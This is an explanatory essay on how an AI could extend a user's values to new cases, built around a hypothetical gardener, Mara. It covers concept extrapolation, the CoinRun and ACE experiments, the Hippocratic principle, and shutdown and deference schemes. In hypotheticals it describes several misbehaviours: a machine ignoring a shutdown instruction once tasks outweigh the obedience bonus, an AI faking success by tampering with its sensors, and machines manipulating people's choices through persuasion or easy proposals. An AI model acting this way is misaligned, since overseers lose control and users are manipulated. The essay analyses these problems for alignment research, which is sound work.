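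People learn a concept from cases where several features occur together. On Mara's street, everyone who chatted over the fence also had a body and grew older. If a new case has only some of those features, people can extend the concept in more than one way. Armstrong calls this model splintering, and the task of extending the concept well "concept extrapolation".

His *model splintering formalism* defines a model by a set of features, a set of environments, and a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. A new model refines an old one if it covers all the old environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. Let q(e) be what an environment e looks like once you forget the new features. A reward R in the old model can carry over to the new one as any reward R* for which

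R*(e) = R(q(e))

in every environment that the old model covered. Mara's machine refines her model when it adds the feature "runs on a server". The plain goal and the bodily goal both satisfy the equation, because they agree about everybody who has a body. They disagree about uploads, which the old model didn't cover, so her reward splinters.

Not every discovery does this. When Mara learns that viruses cause colds, there is only one sensible way to carry over her concept of "healthy". Armstrong told Filan in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) that a concept sometimes has one clear extrapolation, sometimes several, and sometimes a mixture. He places changes of ontology at one end of a continuum and much smaller changes at the other.

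The equation alone allows too many rewards. For example, a reward that counts every healthy neighbour except whoever moves into number six next Tuesday also agrees with the past. If contrived rewards like this counted, every reward would splinter at every change. Armstrong therefore allows only "natural" continuations, roughly those that are simple to describe. How simple a continuation is depends on the language used to describe it, as in superimitation, but this matters less here because the simplicity test only needs to keep both of Mara's goals on the list, not select one.

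Armstrong wants an AI to grow more cautious as its reward splinters further, and to ask for human feedback only when this happens, since feedback is slow and expensive. He distinguishes a preference that someone has but hasn't expressed in enough detail from one that is itself undefined. More feedback helps with the first, but the AI needs another way to resolve the ambiguity in the second.

A machine may get no warning that it is going wrong. A classifier trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs will misclassify white cats without adding any feature to its model, so a machine that checked for errors only when its model changed would miss this one. Armstrong wants detection to cover errors with and without a model change, as a matter of degree, but nobody can promise that it will catch every case.

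A machine that pursues several possible goals also wastes effort on things Mara might value but doesn't. Armstrong accepts that the ambiguity may never go away completely. He thinks the waste is often worth accepting to avoid maximising the wrong goal, especially if extra resources bring people less and less benefit. A harder objection is that a machine whose utility function is a fixed blend of goals has no reason to help Mara make up her mind. It might even hinder her, because once she had decided, she would want a different machine.

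### The coin and the right-hand wall

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on a simple video game of the same name. A character starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and lava, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere.

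An agent with ordinary training reached the coin in 59.1% of test levels, barely more than the 55.5% for a program that always moved right. The trained agent would run past the coin and jump against the right-hand wall until time ran out.

The researchers' own method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), let an agent explore 50 of the new levels without any reward. ACE compared what the agent saw there with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, which matched "go right" and "get the coin". The agent could then show a person one picture of success under each candidate and ask which was correct. After this single answer and more practice, it reached the coin in 71.7% of levels. A "prudent" version, which maximised the average of the two rewards without asking anyone, reached it in 65.4%.

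The average works well in this game because an agent can often get the coin and then go on to the wall. Mara's machine can't do the same with its two goals. The upload plan scores 20 on the plain goal and 8 on the bodily goal, for an average of 14, so the ordinary plan wins with 17. The result no longer depends on which goal takes fewer bits to state, but it does depend on which goals are on the list. If the machine finds four slightly different versions of the plain goal and one bodily goal, the upload plan's average rises to (4 × 20 + 8) / 5 = 17.6, and the machine builds the town.

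A later version, which Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues describe in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), is better at finding the candidates. It trains several classifiers at once, all of which have to fit the labelled examples. It then picks out the unlabelled examples from the new situation on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those. It leaves the other new examples alone so that it doesn't push the classifiers into artificial disagreements.

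The designers have to guess a minimum for how often the concepts fail to coincide in the new data. Across six image and text datasets, a version set to 10% outperformed competing methods when the true rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. A version set to 50% did best when the rate was 50% or more and did badly below that. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that earlier methods of this type are also highly sensitive to the distribution of the data.

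Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a test in which a model has to tell whether something really happened or somebody tampered with the sensors that reported it. ACE was competitive with other methods, even though it didn't use the untrustworthy sensor readings. This test is closer to a real safety problem than one involving a coin, because an AI that controls its own sensors could fake success.

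In Mara's case, these results support the part of the proposal in which the machine finds the gap. A machine that had seen some uploads might well discover by itself that "healthy neighbour" could mean two things, but it would still need a few correct labels from the new situation to choose between them. The person labelling CoinRun could pick the right picture because they knew the game was about coins, but Mara in March didn't know whether her values were about bodies.

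### Doing no worse than Mara alone

Kosoy has proposed a limit on what an AI may do that doesn't require it to pick the right goal. Under her Hippocratic principle, an AI should do nothing that is likely, by the user's own beliefs, to leave the user worse off than if she had acted alone. One way to write it is

Pr[V(machine) ≥ V(Mara alone)] ≥ 1 − ε.

V is the utility Mara would expect, given her own beliefs, if the machine acted or if she did. The probability reflects the machine's uncertainty about its world and about what she believes and wants. The designers choose ε, the risk of failure they will tolerate.

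Suppose that Mara would score 15 on her own, and that the machine gives the plain goal a probability of 8/9 and the bodily goal 1/9. The ordinary plan scores 17 on both goals, so it is certain to pass. The upload plan beats 15 only on the plain goal, so it passes with a probability of about 0.89. If ε is 0.05, the machine is not allowed to build the town, although a machine that maximised expected utility would have built it. If ε is 0.2, the town is allowed. The principle does make the machine more cautious, but how much more depends on the ε its designers choose.

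It also has a safe default. A machine that never does anything leaves Mara acting alone, so the two values are equal and the condition holds. (Stopping halfway is different. If Mara goes on holiday in July because the machine waters the beans, the machine can't satisfy the principle by putting down the hose.)

So far the example has assumed that Mara has beliefs about the upload plan. If she has none, V(machine) is undefined, and somebody has to decide how to treat the missing value. The machine could count it as a failure. It would then leave the town unbuilt, but it would also have to refuse to copy itself, simulate anybody, or use a cure made by a process she had never heard of. This would rule out much of what makes the machine more useful than a second gardener.

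It could instead use the closest beliefs she does have, but that is worse. In March, Mara would take a brain scanner for a kind of X-ray machine and a rack of servers for a noisy cabinet. If she saw twelve neighbours go in for scans, she would expect them to come home healthy the same day. The upload plan is harmless according to her beliefs, so the principle permits it.

Explaining the plan first would give her real beliefs about it, but the explanation would shape the verdict, as it does in any hypothetical interview. The machine could also assign her a range of values for the unknown number, say from 0 to 20, and require the lowest value to be at least 15. This rule forbids the same things as counting a missing number as a failure.

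False beliefs cause a milder version of the problem. If the machine knows that the well is contaminated but Mara is sure it is clean, she sees only loss in closing it, so the principle forbids the machine from doing so. The machine may still tell her about the contamination if she expects no harm from being told.

### Asking, and accepting "I can't compare them"

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study when a robot has reason to ask a person before acting. They build on a game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which the robot's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, which are unknown to it. The robot can carry out a new plan, keep things as they are, or propose the plan to the person, who either lets the robot proceed or switches it off. In their version, the robot learns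 about the person's utility function from a record of her choices.

Suppose Mara's machine estimates that a clinic is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to her, and the present situation is worth 5. Building the clinic without asking has an expected value of 6. If the machine asks and Mara always chooses correctly, she accepts a clinic worth 10 and turns down one worth 2, for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. Asking a person who makes no mistakes is never worse than acting without her, because she picks the better option whatever the clinic is worth to her.

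If Mara picks the wrong option one time in ten, asking is worth 7.1 and is still the best choice. But if the machine is certain that the clinic is worth 10, asking is worth only 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, which is less than 10, so the machine builds without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that when people make mistakes, a robot that is certain of their utilities never does best by asking. Whether an uncertain robot does best by asking depends on the case. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utilities never asked.

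People can look as if they are making mistakes when they are not. Suppose Mara cares about her neighbours' minds and about their bodies, and has never settled how to weigh them. The upload plan scores 20 for minds and 8 for bodies, while the ordinary plan scores 17 for both. If she puts a weight of w on minds and the rest on bodies, the upload plan is worth 8 + 12w, which beats 17 when w is above 3/4. She will answer if someone makes her choose, but if her weight wavers around 3/4, she may pick the upload plan on Monday and reject it on Tuesday. A machine that assumes she has a single utility function will treat this as an error, and if it is also certain of its estimate of that function, it will stop asking her.

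Benavoli and colleagues think that common methods for training language models have this flaw from the start, because they make people choose between two answers even when the answers are not comparable. They propose letting people say when this is the case. The robot then keeps a list of utilities for each plan and counts one plan as better only if it dominates the other, for instance by being at least as good on every item and better on one. They prove that, with this change, no other option dominates asking if the person chooses rationally. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one, since asking may not dominate the other options. When neither plan dominates, the robot stays undecided and takes no action.

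The game also assumes that the robot can ask someone who knows her own utilities. After March, Mara's machine would already have influenced her, and its choice of questions would influence her further. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a strategy they call "corporate", in which the robot proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept. A machine using this strategy might offer to repaint Mara's shed, which she is 99% likely to accept, before it mentioned a clinic that would do far more good but that she is only 80% likely to accept.

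Benavoli and colleagues' second game adds an instruction to shut down. The person's values about shutdown can be simple and complete even if everything else is uncertain, because Mara in March could want the machine to stop when told without knowing what it might be doing at the time. A finite bonus for obeying isn't enough. If obedience is worth 50 and each finished task is worth 3, seventeen tasks are worth 51 and the machine has a reason to ignore the instruction. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 3 and infinity plus 7 can't be ranked, so the machine could no longer choose between tasks. Instead, they have the machine compare plans by obedience first and consider the tasks only to break ties. What counts as obedience has to depend on the instruction, so that the machine has no reason to press the shutdown button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it.

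They warn that vaguer rules are harder to rank above everything else. A robot that gave absolute priority to not killing anyone could never drive a car, since every journey carries some risk of a death. Shutdown is easier to rank first, they argue, as long as something else can take over safely, as a pilot takes over from an autopilot. The simulated town would remove that safeguard. If the machine runs the neighbours' minds, switching it off stops the neighbours too, and Mara never settled whether that kills twelve people.

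### When every completion must approve

A stricter design would let the machine take an action only if it is acceptable under every completion of Mara's values, meaning every way of filling in the missing comparisons. In this example, the completions differ only in u, the value of an upload, while a healthy neighbour is worth 1 and a dead one 0. If the machine does nothing, the garden suffers, some neighbours stay ill, and the score is 10.

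| Option | u = 0 | u = 1/2 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload plan | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Ordinary plan | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the rule permits an option only when every completion ranks it best, it forbids all three options. The completion with u = 1 ranks the upload plan above the ordinary plan, the other two completions don't rank the upload plan best, and no completion ranks doing nothing best. The machine must still take one of the options, because doing nothing is one of them.

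Weaker rules avoid the deadlock. One rules out an option only if some other option scores higher under every completion. This removes doing nothing, which the ordinary plan always beats, but it leaves the machine free to build the town. Another permits any plan that scores at least as well as doing nothing under every completion. The ordinary plan passes, and the upload plan fails because it scores 8 when u is 0. This second rule gives the answer most people would want, and it resembles the Hippocratic principle with no tolerance for risk.

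That rule works only while doing nothing is neutral and Mara's values leave no gaps in scoring the ordinary plan. Suppose the ordinary plan needs five copies of the machine, and her values leave open whether each copy is worth anything from minus 2 to plus 2 points. The plan's score could now be anywhere from 7 to 27. Some completions put it below 10, so the rule no longer allows the machine even to look after the garden. If the five copies are already running, the machine also has no neutral way to do nothing, because leaving them running is bad under some completions and deleting them is bad under others.

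How much the rule forbids therefore depends on which completions count. If the designer admits only values of u above 1/2, the rule allows the town, because its lowest score is then more than 14. If the designer admits every completion that Mara's past doesn't exclude, the machine will hardly ever act.

A machine that leaves comparisons open also needs to remember the options it has turned down. Suppose it swaps the ordinary plan, worth 17, for the upload plan, and then swaps the upload plan for a shoddier version of the ordinary plan, worth 16. Neither swap was clearly a mistake, because the upload plan is worth more than 17 under some completions and less than 16 under others. But together the swaps leave Mara with a plan that is worse than the original under every completion. The machine can prevent this by refusing anything clearly worse than an option it has already turned down. Each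 refusal then depends on an earlier choice that her values didn't settle, however, and after enough such choices the machine may behave much as if it had completed her preferences.

### Leaving it to later people

Mara's values might instead determine who should decide. She could want the street's residents ten years from now to decide for themselves about the town, and the machine could act on that wish without knowing what they will choose.

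A critic of PreDCA doubted that this escapes lock-in. He expected the user's values to leave many decisions to future humanity, but the AI would infer those values from the untidy behaviour of particular people at a particular time. It might not be able to separate what nearly everyone agrees on from the quirks of one civilisation. For example, Mara's street has always settled things by a show of hands in the village hall. Her machine might treat this as part of what she means by a fair decision and preserve it, so that people who can't get to the hall would still have no say long after everyone had forgotten the reason.

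Kosoy replied that she doesn't consider lock-in a meaningful concern. The critic took her to mean that satisfying people's current preferences is what matters, which may include wanting humanity to flourish in the long term, and that humanity has no "potential" worth protecting apart from what anyone prefers. He pointed out that most people in the effective altruism movement would probably disagree. Kosoy agreed, and said she thinks most of them are confused about ethics.

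Fixed values need not lead to a fixed future if Mara wants her successors to choose freely. Leake gives a similar reply to the same charge against QACI. But if Mara never considered how later people should decide, or who counts as one of them, the machine has to settle those questions before it can leave any others to them.

The machine will also have spent ten years shaping the people it hands over to. Suppose it interprets Mara's wish as "satisfy as many of the twelve neighbours as possible". It predicts that if it says nothing about uploads, only three will want the town, so it can satisfy nine by not building it. If it holds a friendly information evening every month, ten will want the town, so it can satisfy ten by building it. It therefore has a reason to hold the evenings, which is the incentive the cut-off was meant to remove.

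One fix is to reward the machine equally for carrying out whatever the neighbours decide. It then gains nothing by swaying them, but it still has to do something about the evenings, and either choice affects the result. Another fix is to follow what the neighbours would have decided without the machine's influence. But neighbours whom the machine has never influenced know no more about uploads than Mara did in March, so their values have the same gap. The machine has had the most opportunity to change the people who have lived alongside it long enough to understand the town.

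Counting the votes raises Mara's question again. If one willing neighbour becomes an upload and the machine makes thirty copies of him, which then lead separate lives, there are 31 uploads and 11 people with bodies. Whether the uploads may vote depends on whether they are later people in Mara's sense.

Deference is still useful for deciding what to do first. The machine can build the clinic now and leave the neighbours to build the town later, but if the scans destroyed the neighbours' bodies, nobody could go back to the clinic. A wish for later people to decide is a reason to prefer plans that keep both options available, even when the machine can't tell what a fair decision would be.

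Current AI companies also write down values before a model meets the cases they will apply to. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in May 2024. It combines firm rules with defaults that developers and users can adjust, and sets out whose instructions take priority in a chain of command. Where instructions don't settle the matter, the model should use its judgement within the firm rules, which is nearly the opposite of leaving the gap open. The developer, not the user, fixed these values and can rewrite them after seeing what the model does, whereas Mara's values stay as they were in March.
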